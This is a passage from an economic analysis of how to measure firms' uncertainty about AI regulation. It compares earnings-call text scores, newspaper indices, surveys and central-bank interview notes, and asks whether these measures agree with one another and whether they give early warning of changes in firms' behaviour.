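Word lists miss concerns that speakers express in other words. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *From Transcripts to Insights*, gave 69,969 transcripts from January 2018 to March 2023 to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT. For each call, the model wrote a *summary* and an *assessment* of each of three subjects: political risk, climate risk and AI risk. The summary had to stick to what the speakers said, while the assessment could also use the model's general knowledge and judgment.

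The score is the length of the model's text divided by the length of the call, or zero if the model found nothing relevant. The median score for political assessments was 0.011, which is about 80 words on a 7,500-word call.

On calls in 2018, analysts asked the South Korean phone company SK Telecom about a proposal to separate phone sales from service contracts. The word-pair measure found no political risk for the company that year, while the model's assessment ranked it near the top and included an explanation.

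Over time, the model's political scores and the word-pair scores rise and fall together, with peaks in 2020. For individual calls, however, the correlations between the model's scores and the word-pair scores are only 0.12 to 0.15 for political and climate risk. Kim and colleagues found that the model's scores better predicted the volatility of a company's shares in the next quarter, and that the word-pair scores added nothing once the model's scores were in the regression. The model's assessments also did better than its summaries.

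That last result complicates measuring *perceived* uncertainty, because an assessment contains the model's inferences as well as the company's views. After one call by a chip company, the summary of climate risk was empty because nobody had mentioned it, but the assessment discussed energy use, electronic waste and environmental regulations. An assessment of AI rules could similarly report great uncertainty for a company whose executives had never thought about the law. The assessment may be a better guide to the share price, but the summary is closer to what the company perceives.

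The AI risk score predicted volatility clearly only in the later period, from January 2022 to March 2023. For 2018 to 2021, nearly 60% of calls had a score of zero, so there was little variation that could predict volatility. The score rose most sharply in the first quarter of 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Kim and colleagues argue that this timing supports the measure, since AI became an important risk for most companies only then. But the later period is only five quarters long, and the effect is small. A rise of one standard deviation in the score went with a rise of 0.03 standard deviations in expected volatility.

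"AI risk" here also covers much more than regulation. The model's assessments mostly discuss whether AI could replace or assist the company's main business and whether the company depends on AI. The assessment of a Microsoft call is a long account of the company's leadership in AI and the strong demand for its services, and every sentence of it adds to Microsoft's AI risk score. The score therefore seems to identify companies that are active in AI, which fits the finding that companies with high scores filed more AI patents and, in the later period, invested more.

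### More regulation or less

*Measuring the Cost of Regulation* (Calomiris, Mamaysky and Yang, 2026) uses a score called NetReg, which is positive when the regulatory burden is growing. The score starts from words that begin with "regulat" and uses two further lists, one of words that suggest more regulation and one of words that suggest less. The data cover calls from 2009 to 2019 and leave out financial companies.

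The paper distinguishes "compliance risk", which is uncertainty about what regulators will demand in future, from operating costs, which are what a company spends on following rules. These correspond closely to uncertainty and burden. NetReg mixes the two, so the paper tries to tell them apart by what happens to companies afterwards. Both should slow growth. Compliance risk should also make companies borrow less and lead investors to require higher returns, whereas operating costs should quickly reduce profit margins.

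They find all of these effects, mostly weaker for large companies. They conclude that both costs matter and that compliance risk probably matters more, though they say they cannot formally test how much each contributes. The evidence is indirect, because companies might borrow less for other reasons after bad news about regulation. NetReg is a limited measure of uncertainty, because a strict and perfectly clear new rule would raise it.

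The researchers score the executives' presentation and the question session of each call separately, which is useful for measuring uncertainty about AI regulation. The presentation better predicts growth and profits, while only the question session predicts share returns over the following month. They attribute this to executives raising important new regulation themselves, which leaves less for analysts to discover. For the AI Act, this would mean that a count of the whole call could hide a shift from analysts asking about the Act to executives raising it unasked.

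NetReg also has almost no correlation with the political risk score of Hassan and colleagues, although both come from earnings calls. Measures based on the word "regulation" and on political phrases near words for risk are evidently not interchangeable.

### Separating bad news about AI from doubt

The most recent version of the word-count approach, in a 2025 article by Hassan and colleagues, is simpler than the original. It counts the sentences that mention both a topic and a risk word, then divides that by the total number of sentences in the call. It also counts positive and negative sentences about the topic, so each company gets separate scores for how risky and how bad it says a development is.

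Their examples from AI show the difference between bad news and uncertainty. Chegg, an education company, told investors that students were leaving its subscription service for ChatGPT, which was bad news but involved little uncertainty. Spotify and News Corp stressed that they did not know how intellectual property rules would develop or whether regulation would change. They score higher on AI risk than Chegg, and at least part of their risk is regulatory.

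Companies that linked AI to risk more often also invested less, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found for their AI risk score in 2022 and early 2023. The results probably differ because this measure counts only sentences that contain a risk word, while the language model behind Kim and colleagues' score can count a description of a thriving AI business as "AI risk". Two measures with the same name can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether AI risk holds back investment.

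Nobody seems to have applied this method to AI rules alone, though it would only need a third list, with terms such as "AI Act" and "state legislation". But such sentences are rare. In the third quarter of 2016, just after Britain voted to leave the EU, 0.029% of all sentences in calls around the world linked Brexit to risk. If a call has about 400 sentences, that is about one such sentence for every nine calls, even though Brexit was one of the largest political shocks of the decade. Doubts about AI rules are probably even rarer, so most companies would score zero in most quarters. The method could track the average for an industry or country, but it could hardly rank individual companies.

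### Counting mentions

FactSet's counts are the simplest measures based on company text. They record how many earnings calls mention a given word, counting each call once however often the word is said. Between 15 September and 4 December 2025, 306 S&P 500 companies had calls that mentioned "AI", then the highest number in at least ten years. By contrast, the count for "uncertainty" fell from 415 calls in the first quarter of 2025 to 282 in the second and 201 in the third.

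Estrada links the high first-quarter number to President Trump's new tariffs, and mentions of "tariff" followed the same pattern. The fall by half is therefore almost useless as evidence about AI rules. Over the same months, the US Senate dropped the moratorium on state AI laws and EU duties for general-purpose models took effect, but trade news would have masked any effect these had on the count.

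A useful count would include only calls that mention AI and uncertainty in the same sentence, or at least close together. Counting all calls that contain both words is not enough. If about 500 companies held calls, 306 mentioned AI and 201 mentioned uncertainty, about 123 calls would contain both words even if the two topics were unrelated.

Another simple measure is the number of companies that name AI regulation as a risk in their annual reports. American companies must describe their main risks in these reports, so almost every large company has a section where the subject could appear. Shen quotes two examples. Apple's 2023 report lists AI among many subjects, from antitrust to privacy, on which it faces "complex and changing laws and regulations". Fox's 2024 report is more specific, saying that several states have introduced or passed laws on disclosing the use of AI in political ads,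 which may affect Fox's sales of those ads.

A yes-or-no count treats these two companies alike, although Fox identifies particular laws and the part of its business they could hurt, while Apple's sentence would be true of almost any global company in any year. Lawyers have good reason to add sentences like Apple's, because American law protects companies that warn investors about the main risks from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, and an extra warning has little downside.

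For the same reason, companies rarely remove a warning. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that the section in which managers discuss results changes little from one annual report to the next, with a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical wording. Risk warnings are probably at least as stable. The number of companies that name AI regulation can therefore rise as lawyers copy one another, but it will hardly fall when a rule becomes clear. For example, a company that had warned about unsettled AI rules would still have reason to keep the warning in its next report after the Digital Omnibus settled the dates of the high-risk duties in July 2026.

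Counting changes between a company's annual reports would be more informative. A researcher could record when the company first names a particular AI law, when it replaces "may be subject to" with "are subject to", and when it drops a warning. Because companies publish only one report a year, these records would still show only roughly when uncertainty changed.

### Who is speaking, and why

According to a 2025 article by Hassan and colleagues, the language of earnings calls has become more positive because executives have learned to avoid words that might trigger automatic trades. They say this is easy to correct by comparing companies only within the same quarter. That correction works only if all companies adjust their language to the same degree.

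Akyildirim, Danisman and Ongena (2025), in *AI Employment and Political Risk Disclosures in Earnings Calls*, studied 929 listed American companies and found that those with more AI staff disclose significantly less political risk on their earnings calls. They suggest that companies may use AI tools to avoid phrases that sound bad, and that AI may improve their risk management so that they have less to disclose. If the first explanation is important, measures based on earnings calls will understate uncertainty in the companies that AI rules affect most.

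Companies that want lighter rules have a motive to exaggerate their doubts about regulation on earnings calls, as in surveys. But telling investors that a product may be illegal can hurt the share price, so executives probably exaggerate less on calls.

Analysts strongly influence which subjects come up on earnings calls, since their questions take up most of the time. They ask about what could move the share price in the next few quarters. A duty that starts in December 2027 may never come up, even if the company's lawyers debate it every week. After one analyst asks about a new law, others may ask other companies the same question, which would raise the count of mentions even if no company has become more uncertain.

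Hassan and colleagues defend earnings calls as evidence partly because time is short, so participants are likely to spend it on what matters. Companies also face penalties for materially misleading statements, analysts can challenge an evasive answer at once, and investors can later compare what executives said with what the company did. Several of the researchers founded a company that sells tools for analysing calls, so they have an interest in this argument, but it is reasonable, and survey respondents face no similar consequences for careless answers.

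The legal argument is weaker for claims of uncertainty than for claims of fact, though. A court can establish whether a company hid a fall in sales much more easily than whether an executive who called the AI Act unclear really found it so. Companies are also more liable for hiding risks than for exaggerating them, so the easiest way to avoid liability is to mention every risk.

The frequency of calls is a more solid advantage. In the eight months between the proposal and the publication of the Digital Omnibus, most listed companies that report quarterly held at least two calls. The EU survey had one wave in that time, and its respondents answered on different dates. A researcher could use calls to check whether talk of uncertain deadlines grew from one quarter to the next and stopped in autumn 2026.

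Earnings calls provide no data on companies that never hold them, and no correction can make up for this. The 2025 article uses calls from 12,805 companies in 89 countries, while the EU survey represents 1.53 million firms, very few of which are listed on a stock exchange. AI start-ups and open-source projects are also mostly absent from calls, and surveys tend to miss them too. Calomiris and colleagues found that regulation generally harms small companies more than large ones, even among listed companies, so unclear rules may well affect the absent firms most.

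## Whether the measures agree with one another

Surveys, newspaper indices and company text have different flaws. Journalists' choices affect newspaper indices but not Eurostat's survey, for example, and earnings calls leave out start-ups. If the measures still rose and fell together, they would most likely be tracking something real. Psychologists call this convergent validity. They also test for discriminant validity, which here means that the measures should move more closely with one another than with measures of other things, such as stock-market volatility or the volume of news about AI.

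The usual measure of agreement between two series is their correlation, which runs from −1 (they always move in opposite directions) to 1 (they always move together). Its square is the share of the variation in one series that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.8 means 64% and one of 0.2 means 4%.

### What the AI Uncertainty index moves with

Reyes compared the AIU index with four established American measures over the 112 months from January 2016 to April 2025. The AIU index had a correlation of 0.2 with the Economic Policy Uncertainty index, −0.1 with each of two measures of expected stock-market volatility, and −0.2 with an index of real economic uncertainty, which tracks how hard the economy is to forecast. The four established measures had correlations of 0.4 to 1.0 with one another.

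Reyes concludes that the AIU index captures a kind of uncertainty that the others miss. AI raises doubts about how the economy will work, such as which occupations will survive, whereas the older measures mostly track swings within a familiar economy. News about AI also mixes hopes of higher productivity with fears for jobs, while news of a financial crisis is nearly all bad. In 2020 the pandemic sent the other measures up sharply, but the AIU index barely moved. From late 2022 the AIU index climbed while the others stayed fairly flat.

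The AIU index is probably distinct from measures such as stock-market volatility, but its low correlations with them don't show that it measures uncertainty. An index of press attention to AI would have the same low correlations. The closest known match to the AIU index is Reyes's own count of all articles on AI and the economy, which accounts for 99% of its variation.

Noise can also lower a correlation. If only part of each index's variation is signal, the correlation one observes is

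observed correlation = true correlation × √(signal share of A × signal share of B)

If two indices had a true correlation of 0.8 and half the variation in each were noise, their measured correlation would be 0.4. But for errors in the AIU index alone to lower the correlation from 0.8 to 0.2, about 94% of that index's variation would have to be noise. An index that noisy would be unlikely to stay low for almost seven years and then climb after ChatGPT came out. The low correlation is therefore better explained by the indices measuring different subjects than by noise.

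Correlations almost as low as 0.2 also occur between indices built by the same method. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* reports that monthly changes in the Polish index have a correlation of 0.26 with changes in the American index and 0.25 with changes in the global one, all of which follow the method of Baker and colleagues. Like Reyes, the paper concludes that its series is distinct. Noise may matter more in the Polish index, since human reviewers confirmed only 70.2% of the articles that the software had flagged.

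The Polish comparison uses monthly changes, which are a fairer test than the levels Reyes used. The AIU index was low for the first 83 months of the sample and high for most of the last 29. Its correlation in levels with any other measure therefore depends heavily on whether that measure averaged higher before or after ChatGPT's release, and the earlier period includes the pandemic.

Reyes also ran a test that avoids this problem, comparing the part of the AIU index that general AI news does not explain with unexpected movements in the four other measures. None of the four accounts for more than 2% of that part. But that part is only 1% of the index's variation, and it may consist largely of random differences in how often journalists write words such as "risk", which would not correlate with the other measures anyway.

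Testing convergence requires a second measure of uncertainty about AI. The closest is the cable-news index by Romih and colleagues, which overlaps with the AIU index from January 2022 to May 2024. It peaked in May 2023, the month of the AIU index's second-largest surprise. This shows some agreement between two sets of journalists, but cable coverage of AI as a whole peaked in the same month, so both indices may reflect only when AI was in the news.

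### Trade policy, a better-measured case

In *The economic effects of trade policy uncertainty*, Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues (2019) measured uncertainty about American trade policy in three ways. One is the share of articles in seven newspapers that mention both trade policy and uncertainty. Another is the share of listed companies that mention the two together on their earnings calls.

The third measure uses no text. It is based on the average tariff rate, which is customs duties divided by the value of imports before duty. A statistical model predicts each quarter's rate from the previous quarter's and estimates how large the prediction errors tend to be at that time. Large errors mean tariffs have become hard to predict. The typical error was 0.22 percentage points.

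Caldara and colleagues compared the series on charts and found the newspaper and earnings-call measures "remarkably well-aligned" between 2005 and 2018. The newspaper and tariff measures, which go back to 1960, both have their two big spikes in 1971, when President Nixon put a surprise 10% tax on imports, and in 1975, when President Ford raised fees on imported oil. They differ in the early 1960s, when President Kennedy proposed a new approach to trade, and in the early 1990s, around the negotiation of the North American Free Trade Agreement. The newspaper index rose both times, but the tariff measure did not, because it responds only when tariffs change.

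This evidence is much stronger than any that exists for an AI instrument, but the match between newspapers and calls deserves some caution. Trade uncertainty was very low for most of the period and then jumped. Among companies in farming, mining and manufacturing, the share mentioning it rose from 2.8% in 2017 to 13.2% in 2018. Two series that stay flat for a decade and then jump together will look alike on a chart even if their smaller movements differ. Executives and analysts also read newspapers, so the two measures are not independent.

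Both may also pick up complaints about cost. The earnings-call measure treats "expect", "future" and "potential" as signs of uncertainty, according to *Supplementary Material for The Economic Effects of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues, 2019). The supplement quotes a late-2018 call from the cabinet maker American Woodmark that had five matches. In the quoted passage, an executive explains that tariffs on Chinese components hurt American companies, which is a statement about cost rather than uncertainty. The tariff measure is valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of words.

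Surveys can also agree with text measures when a shock is large enough. Feingold reports in *Uncertainty is impacting the global economy. But how is it measured?* that the EPU index soared in April 2025, as President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and that 82% of chief economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum around then called uncertainty very high. No AI rule has yet affected nearly every company at once, as tariffs of that size do, so agreement about AI will be harder to find.

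### A measure of AI rules that uses no text

A plain count of the legal deadlines still to come would be a misleading measure of regulatory uncertainty. The count would have been at its highest when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, because most of its deadlines lay ahead, but firms knew all the dates, so timing was fairly certain.

A better measure would count only deadlines that a formal proposal would move or cancel. For the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, that number was zero until the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, and it returned to zero when the Omnibus became law. The US equivalent would be the number of state AI laws that the federal government is trying to override. Lawyers could compile both counts from official records, including for past years.

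Such a count gives a proposal that is almost sure to pass the same weight as a long shot. It also ignores how much would change. *The Economic Effects of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (2019), the conference slides of Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues, deal with the same problem for tariffs. If a tariff will either stay at 2% or rise to 8%, and the chance of a rise is *p*, then

uncertainty = size of the possible change × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

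At even odds, this gives 6 × 0.5 = 3 percentage points. The formula also applies to deadlines, such as the one for the main high-risk duties, which the Omnibus moved by 16 months.

| Forecast chance that the Omnibus passes in time | Uncertainty about the deadline |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 months |
| 50% | 8 months |
| 90% | 4.8 months |
| 100%, after publication | 0 |

The probabilities could come from a panel of lawyers or professional forecasters who answer every month. Panelists would be judging the law, not reporting how their own firms feel, so their answers would not measure perceived uncertainty. Like tariff rates for trade, the answers would serve as a check on whether perceptions change when the rules actually become harder to predict.

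### The AI instruments side by side

| Instrument | Who speaks | How often | Publication delay | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU survey, item on legal clarity | Firms that considered AI but do not use it | Yearly | Six months or more after the answers | Sample of 157,000 firms with 10 or more people |
| Austrian chamber survey (Gavac and Fürst) | Firms with and without AI | Early 2024 and early 2026 | Within the year | 4,261 mostly tiny establishments |
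| Deloitte survey | Senior staff at organisations working with generative AI | Several waves, 2023–24 | A month or more | 2,773 people in 14 countries in the last wave |
| AIU index (Reyes) | Journalists | Monthly | Analysis of August 2026 ends in April 2025 | 20 English-language news outlets |
| Cable-news index (Romih and colleagues) | Presenters and their guests | Monthly | Ends in May 2024 | Three American channels |
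| Shen's earnings-call scores | Executives and analysts | Quarterly | One study | Listed companies |
| FactSet's count of "uncertainty" (Estrada) | Executives and analysts | Quarterly | Days or weeks | S&P 500 companies |

Delays in newspaper indices are avoidable. Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues still update their newspaper measure, and its web page, *Trade Policy Uncertainty (TPU) Index*, listed new monthly and daily data on 2 November 2026. The latest values are preliminary because some newspapers reach the archive late.

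The next table shows how each AI measure moved around the main rule changes. A dash marks a period with no figure to compare.

| Instrument | October 2023: Biden's order | August 2024: AI Act enters into force | January–February 2025: order revoked, first AI Act duties | November 2025–July 2026: Omnibus pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU survey | – | 52.5% in the 2024 wave, mostly before | 53.6% in the 2025 wave | Due in December 2026 |
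| Austrian survey, firms with AI | – | 31% in early 2024 | – | 39% in early 2026 |
| Deloitte, worries about compliance | 28% in October–December | 36% in May–June, 38% in July–September | – | – |
| AIU index, compared with its forecast | 2.4 standard deviations above | Nothing unusual | January 4.8 above, February nothing unusual | – |
| Cable-news index | Below its May 2023 peak | – | – | – |
| Shen | Shares of the companies with most AI talk fell further than others | – | – | – |
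| FactSet, calls mentioning "uncertainty" | – | – | 415, amid new tariffs | – |

The Omnibus is the best test event, and the only figure for it is a single reading from small Austrian firms. For the other events, almost no two instruments have readings from both before and after the same date. In August 2024 Deloitte's figure rose two points, which could be chance, and the AIU index showed no unusual change.

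The AIU index, whose outlets are mostly American or British, also seems to respond more to US policy than to EU policy. Reyes's list of selected AI events includes the European Parliament's June 2023 vote on a draft of the AI Act, but omits the Act's entry into force, the start of its first duties, and the revocation of Biden's order.

The EU survey does not yet have enough data for a useful correlation with any AI text index. It has published only two comparable values for firms that considered AI, and a correlation calculated from two points is always 1 or −1. Even with ten yearly waves, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

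Researchers could find out sooner whether the measures agree by comparing countries within a single year. The EU survey has 2025 data on this question for 22 member states, and with that many countries a correlation of about 0.42 would be statistically significant at the 5% level. They would also need an index of uncertainty about AI rules based on each country's own newspapers, which nobody seems to have built.

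### Why accurate instruments can disagree

Two surveys can both be accurate and still show opposite trends if they sample different firms. In the Austrian survey, legal doubt rose among firms with AI and fell among the rest. The EU survey asks only firms without AI, and Deloitte asks only organisations working with it, so they would probably have reported opposite trends if both had covered those Austrian firms.

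The measures may disagree because large and small firms face different rules. Biden's order and California's SB 53 mainly target developers of the largest models, so they could come up often in a few technology companies' earnings calls without changing answers to the EU survey, which mostly describes small firms. The high-risk duties apply much more widely, because they cover ordinary employers that use AI to screen job applicants, but few of those employers hold earnings calls.

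Even a broad shock affects firms unevenly. Caldara and colleagues found that about 3% of the companies in each industry expressed concern about trade policy uncertainty in 2009. By the end of 2018, the share was close to 30% among makers of durable goods but still no more than 5% in four of the twelve industries. Accurate surveys of hospitals and carmakers would therefore have given different results about trade in 2018.

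Measures also diverge when one tracks how widely possible outcomes vary and another how good or bad they are. In November 2025 the IMF introduced a World Policy Uncertainty Index, which counts words such as "uncertain" where the Economist Intelligence Unit's reports on 71 countries discuss policy or politics. The index had recently reached a record monthly level, but the IMF's sentiment index, which weighs positive words such as "solid" against negative ones such as "crisis", was positive and above its historical average.

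Both indices use reports on the same 71 countries, so a difference in sources cannot explain the gap. The IMF attributes the optimism to better policies, especially in emerging markets, and to businesses' ability to adapt. One index concerns policy and the other the whole economy, so they do not measure the level and spread of the same thing. They still show that a survey of firms' optimism could improve in the same month that a count of references to policy uncertainty reaches a record high.

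The AIU index mixes the level of expectations about AI with their spread. Share prices usually fall when uncertainty rises, but they rise after an unexpected increase in the AIU index. In Reyes's August brief, they fall by about 0.3% after such an increase, but only with adjustments that remove general AI news. The published index therefore seems to contain a good deal of optimism about AI, so there is little reason to expect a survey of worried firms to move with it.

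### Turning interviews into an index

The Reserve Bank of Australia has combined direct contact with firms, as in a survey, with word counts, as in a text index. Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, built an uncertainty index from the bank's notes on about 22,000 interviews with firms and other organisations since 2001.

Staff speak to about 75 contacts a month, mostly executives, and usually meet each one for an hour once a year. They ask nearly everyone the same core questions, on subjects such as demand, investment, wages and prices, and then write a detailed summary, which a colleague who attended the meeting reviews. The index is the share of words in these summaries that appear on a list of 83 uncertainty terms. To make the list, staff cut a standard dictionary down to the words they use for uncertainty, then used software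 to suggest similar words from the notes.

The index peaked during the global financial crisis, around Australia's hung parliament of 2010, early in the pandemic, and just after interest rates began to rise in 2022. It correlates at about 0.4 with the Australian version of the EPU index and with another Australian uncertainty index, and at about 0.25 with expected stock-market volatility. Gray and colleagues infer that firms' own doubts explain some of the movement in all of these measures, and that the new index captures little uncertainty from financial markets.

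As one would hope, the link is closer to measures of the same thing than to a measure of something else, although the gap between 0.4 and 0.25 is not large. Two reasonable measures of general uncertainty in one country, one drawn from firms and one from newspapers, reached only 0.4, so matching that would be a good result for a future survey of AI rules and a newspaper index of the same subject.

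A similar index for AI rules would avoid several of the problems described earlier. Interviews are confidential, so executives have no reason to try to impress investors. They also have little reason to lobby a central bank, because it does not write AI law. Interviewers can ask whether a firm means unclear rules or expensive ones. Most summaries are ready within a week. In the eight months when the Omnibus was pending, a programme of this size would have held about 600 interviews.

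The existing index counts uncertainty about any subject, from sales to interest rates, and none of the 14 topics the bank's software recognises concerns regulation. Adding a topic is quick, since sorting 25 years of notes by a new label takes about two and a half hours, but the shortage of material is harder to fix. If one contact in ten mentioned AI rules, there would be seven or eight relevant interviews a month, too few for a monthly series unless staff began asking every contact about the rules.

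The notes also reflect the staff's wording, because staff organise each firm's comments by theme and adjust the terminology. Gray and colleagues warn that a change in house style could affect any measure that relies on word lists. The bank also has limited direct contact with small firms and hears about them mainly through industry associations, which often have their own position to defend on AI regulation.

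## Whether the measures give early warning

Even if the measures disagree about how uncertain firms are, one that changes before firms' behaviour does could still be useful. A ministry warned months ahead that companies might shelve products could issue guidance before they decided.

### What there would be to warn of

Unclear rules might lead firms to adopt AI more slowly, withhold or delay products, move work abroad, or cut investment. Firms would also like warning of changes to the rules. To test whether a measure gives early warning, researchers need to know when these things happened, but the records for most of them are poor.

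AI adoption is growing so fast that a slowdown would appear only as less growth than there would otherwise have been. Nobody can observe how much AI use among EU firms would have risen in 2025 under clearer rules.

Single deals can distort the investment figures, so one cancelled deal could look like a collapse in investment. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that IT infrastructure took 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but investors from one country accounted for most of that. In the data for EU members alone, infrastructure's share was 28%.

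Companies rarely announce products they have abandoned. The FII Institute (2026), a Riyadh think tank critical of the AI Act, writes that the largest provider of open-source models held back EU releases in 2024 and 2025 because it feared regulatory risk. People noticed because the company was so prominent, but a start-up that drops a feature at the planning stage leaves no public record.

*The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) studied data-centre openings in 158 countries after changes in the law on sending personal data abroad. It found no response in most countries. In some economies that depend on others for computing, openings rose by a third after the law tightened to the level of the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), although people expect stricter law to drive data centres away.

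Changes to the rules have official dates, so they are the easiest events to test the measures against. But a date may pass without resolving the uncertainty. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws set deadlines for federal action, but Whitford and Miller (2026), in *Trump deadlines to discourage state AI laws come and go*, reported three months later that companies were no closer to certainty.

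### Hits, false alarms and lead time

Suppose an analyst has 120 months of an uncertainty index, a period that included six sharp cuts in AI investment. The analyst counts an alarm whenever the index passes a threshold. Four of the 12 alarms come shortly before a cut.

| | A cut followed | No cut followed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4 | 8 |
| No alarm | 2 | 106 |

The index caught two thirds of the events, and two thirds of its alarms were false. How good that record is depends on how long the analyst waits for an event before calling an alarm false. Alarms in 12 randomly chosen months would also catch some events by luck, and they would catch more with a longer wait.

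| Time allowed between alarm and event | Events caught by 12 random alarms, on average |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 of 6 |
| 6 months | 2.9 of 6 |
| 12 months | 4.4 of 6 |

With a limit of three months, random alarms would catch four or more events only about one time in twenty, so the index probably contains some information. With a limit of a year, the index did slightly worse than random alarms would. The analyst therefore has to choose the limit before looking at the data. Even then, catching four out of only six events is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%.

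False alarms matter more when the response is a greater burden. If one alarm in three is right, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if a successful response prevents harm more than three times as great as the burden of each response. Publishing answers to common questions about high-risk systems may well meet this condition. Postponing a law is much less likely to meet it, because that also postpones the protection the law offers.

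The warning must also come early enough to act on. The Digital Omnibus took eight months to get from proposal to publication, not counting the time the Commission spent drafting it. Three months' notice would have been enough for guidance but not for legislation.

Even a perfect measure of uncertainty would not give warning of some events. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare faces regulatory challenges* describes APPRISE, a medical AI project that had been feasible in what the article calls a regulatory "grey area". Under the newer EU rules on medical devices and AI, a large trial required almost as much paperwork as final approval, and the project ended. The rules had become clearer but more burdensome, so an accurate uncertainty index might have fallen just before the project stopped.

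### How a vector autoregression separates a shock from its causes

Most of the evidence on whether uncertainty indices predict anything comes from vector autoregressions (VARs). A VAR is a set of equations that forecasts each of several series, such as an uncertainty index, share prices and employment, from recent values of all of them. If the index tends to rise after share prices fall, the forecast includes that rise, and only the difference between the actual index and the forecast counts as a shock.

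Surprises in the same month are often related. If the index is higher than forecast and shares are lower, monthly data cannot show which moved first, so the researcher has to assume an order. Putting the index first attributes the shared part of the surprises to uncertainty, while putting shares first assumes that uncertainty cannot affect shares until the following month.

The equations then trace what usually follows a shock. In this invented example, half of any rise in the index carries over to the next month. Ninety percent of any shortfall in employment also carries over, and employment falls another 0.1% for each point by which the index was raised the month before.

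| Months after the shock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index, points above normal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Employment, % below normal | 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The index is almost back to normal by the time employment reaches its lowest point. A delay like this would make an index useful as a warning.

The method fails when a variable left out of the equations moves the series. If executives learn in March that demand will weaken, talk about uncertainty that month and cut jobs in June, a VAR with no measure of expected demand will attribute the job losses to uncertainty. The method also struggles with rules that firms know about in advance. Firms already knew about the first AI Act duties when they took effect in February 2025, so any effects would have begun long before then.

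### What the general indices have foreshadowed

Baker and colleagues fitted a VAR to monthly American data from 1985 to 2014, ordering their EPU index first. They traced the effects of a 90-point rise, the index's increase between 2005–06 and 2011–12. Industrial output fell by up to 1.1% and employment by up to 0.35%. In quarterly data, investment fell by about 6%. In a panel of 12 countries, the same rise foreshadowed a drop in output of about 1% and a rise in unemployment of about a quarter of a percentage point.

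Some of this effect may reflect pessimism rather than uncertainty. When Baker and colleagues added a consumer confidence index to the model, the effect on output shrank by a third, or by half if they placed confidence first in the order of variables.

An uncertainty index might predict a downturn for three reasons. Uncertainty may cause the downturn, bad news may raise uncertainty, which then makes the damage worse, or the index may merely summarise information that the other data series lack. The index can give a useful warning in all three cases, but clearer rules would help only in the first two, so a government also needs to know why the index predicts downturns.

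Their evidence from individual firms comes closer to showing causation. Between 1985 and 2012, when the index rose, investment fell more in firms whose industries sold more to the federal government. For a firm that sold a quarter of its output to the government, the index's rise from 2006 to 2012 was associated with a one-time drop of 0.68 percentage points in the quarterly investment rate, which had a median of 4.2%.

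Financial firms are a better guide to the effects of AI rules, because they sell almost nothing to the government and are exposed mainly to regulation. When the newspaper index of uncertainty about financial regulation doubled, their investment rate fell by only about 0.14 points, and the study found no detectable effect on their employment growth. It compared investment with the index in the same quarter, so these results do not show whether the index rises before investment falls.

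In the abstract of their 2015 working paper, Baker and colleagues wrote that policy uncertainty "reduces investment and employment" in policy-sensitive sectors, but in the published article they described the link as an association.

Sinclair and Xie ran the same model on data from January 1985 to August 2020 to compare the tone of regulatory news with the uncertainty expressed in it. The table shows their results for a typical shock of one standard deviation.

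| Shock | Largest fall in output | Largest fall in employment | How long the effect remains significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| News about regulation becomes more negative | 0.35%, after 13 months | 0.2% | Output: months 6 to 15; employment: up to 24 months |
| News about regulation becomes more uncertain | 0.13%, after one month | 0.16%, after one month | One month |

Only the tone of the news gave useful early warning. A monthly index takes weeks to publish, so nobody has time to act on an effect that appears within a month and then disappears. Neither shock had a significant effect on investment, and Sinclair and Xie decline to draw causal conclusions.

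They also split regulation into 14 areas. A rise in uncertainty about labour rules was followed by a lasting fall in output, and the result held when they classified the articles differently. This gives reason to hope that an index for one subject, such as AI, would do better than a general one. But with 14 areas and two outcomes, testing at the 10% level would produce about three significant results by chance.

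Tone also seems to matter for AI. In *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, Kalyani and Li (2026) measured optimism about AI on the earnings calls of listed American companies. They found that growth in capital spending and research in 2025 came entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI.

In the same year, general policy uncertainty reached its highest level on record. *The cost of policy uncertainty on investment* (2026), which the International Chamber of Commerce commissioned from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, puts it at almost 3.5 times its historical average, mainly because of tariffs. The report estimates that uncertainty cost the United States 74 billion dollars of business investment, while an AI investment boom partly hid the loss. Anyone using the general index to predict AI investment would have wrongly expected it to weaken.

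### What the AI Uncertainty index predicts

Reyes tested the AIU index on American data from January 2016 to April 2025. The main estimates use an instrument instead of an assumed order. An instrument is an outside variable that should move with AI uncertainty but with nothing else that affects the economy. The results depend on the choice of instrument.

| Instrument | Share prices | Hours worked | Wages | Employment |
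|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 5% of months with the highest index | +0.6% | Down by less than 0.1% | Close to zero | Brief rise |
| The part of the index that general AI news does not explain | −1.1% | −0.2% | −0.1%, deepening to −0.2% | −0.1%, indistinguishable from zero |
| The same, only in months with a dated AI event | −0.3% | −0.2% | −0.1%, lasting | Close to normal |

The last row comes from the August policy brief. Reyes concludes there that AI uncertainty mainly affects pay and hours rather than jobs, and estimates that it accounts for 21.8% of the unpredicted movement in wages two years ahead but only 1.9% of that in employment. The fall in share prices is less certain, because its estimated size changed nearly fourfold between the two versions.

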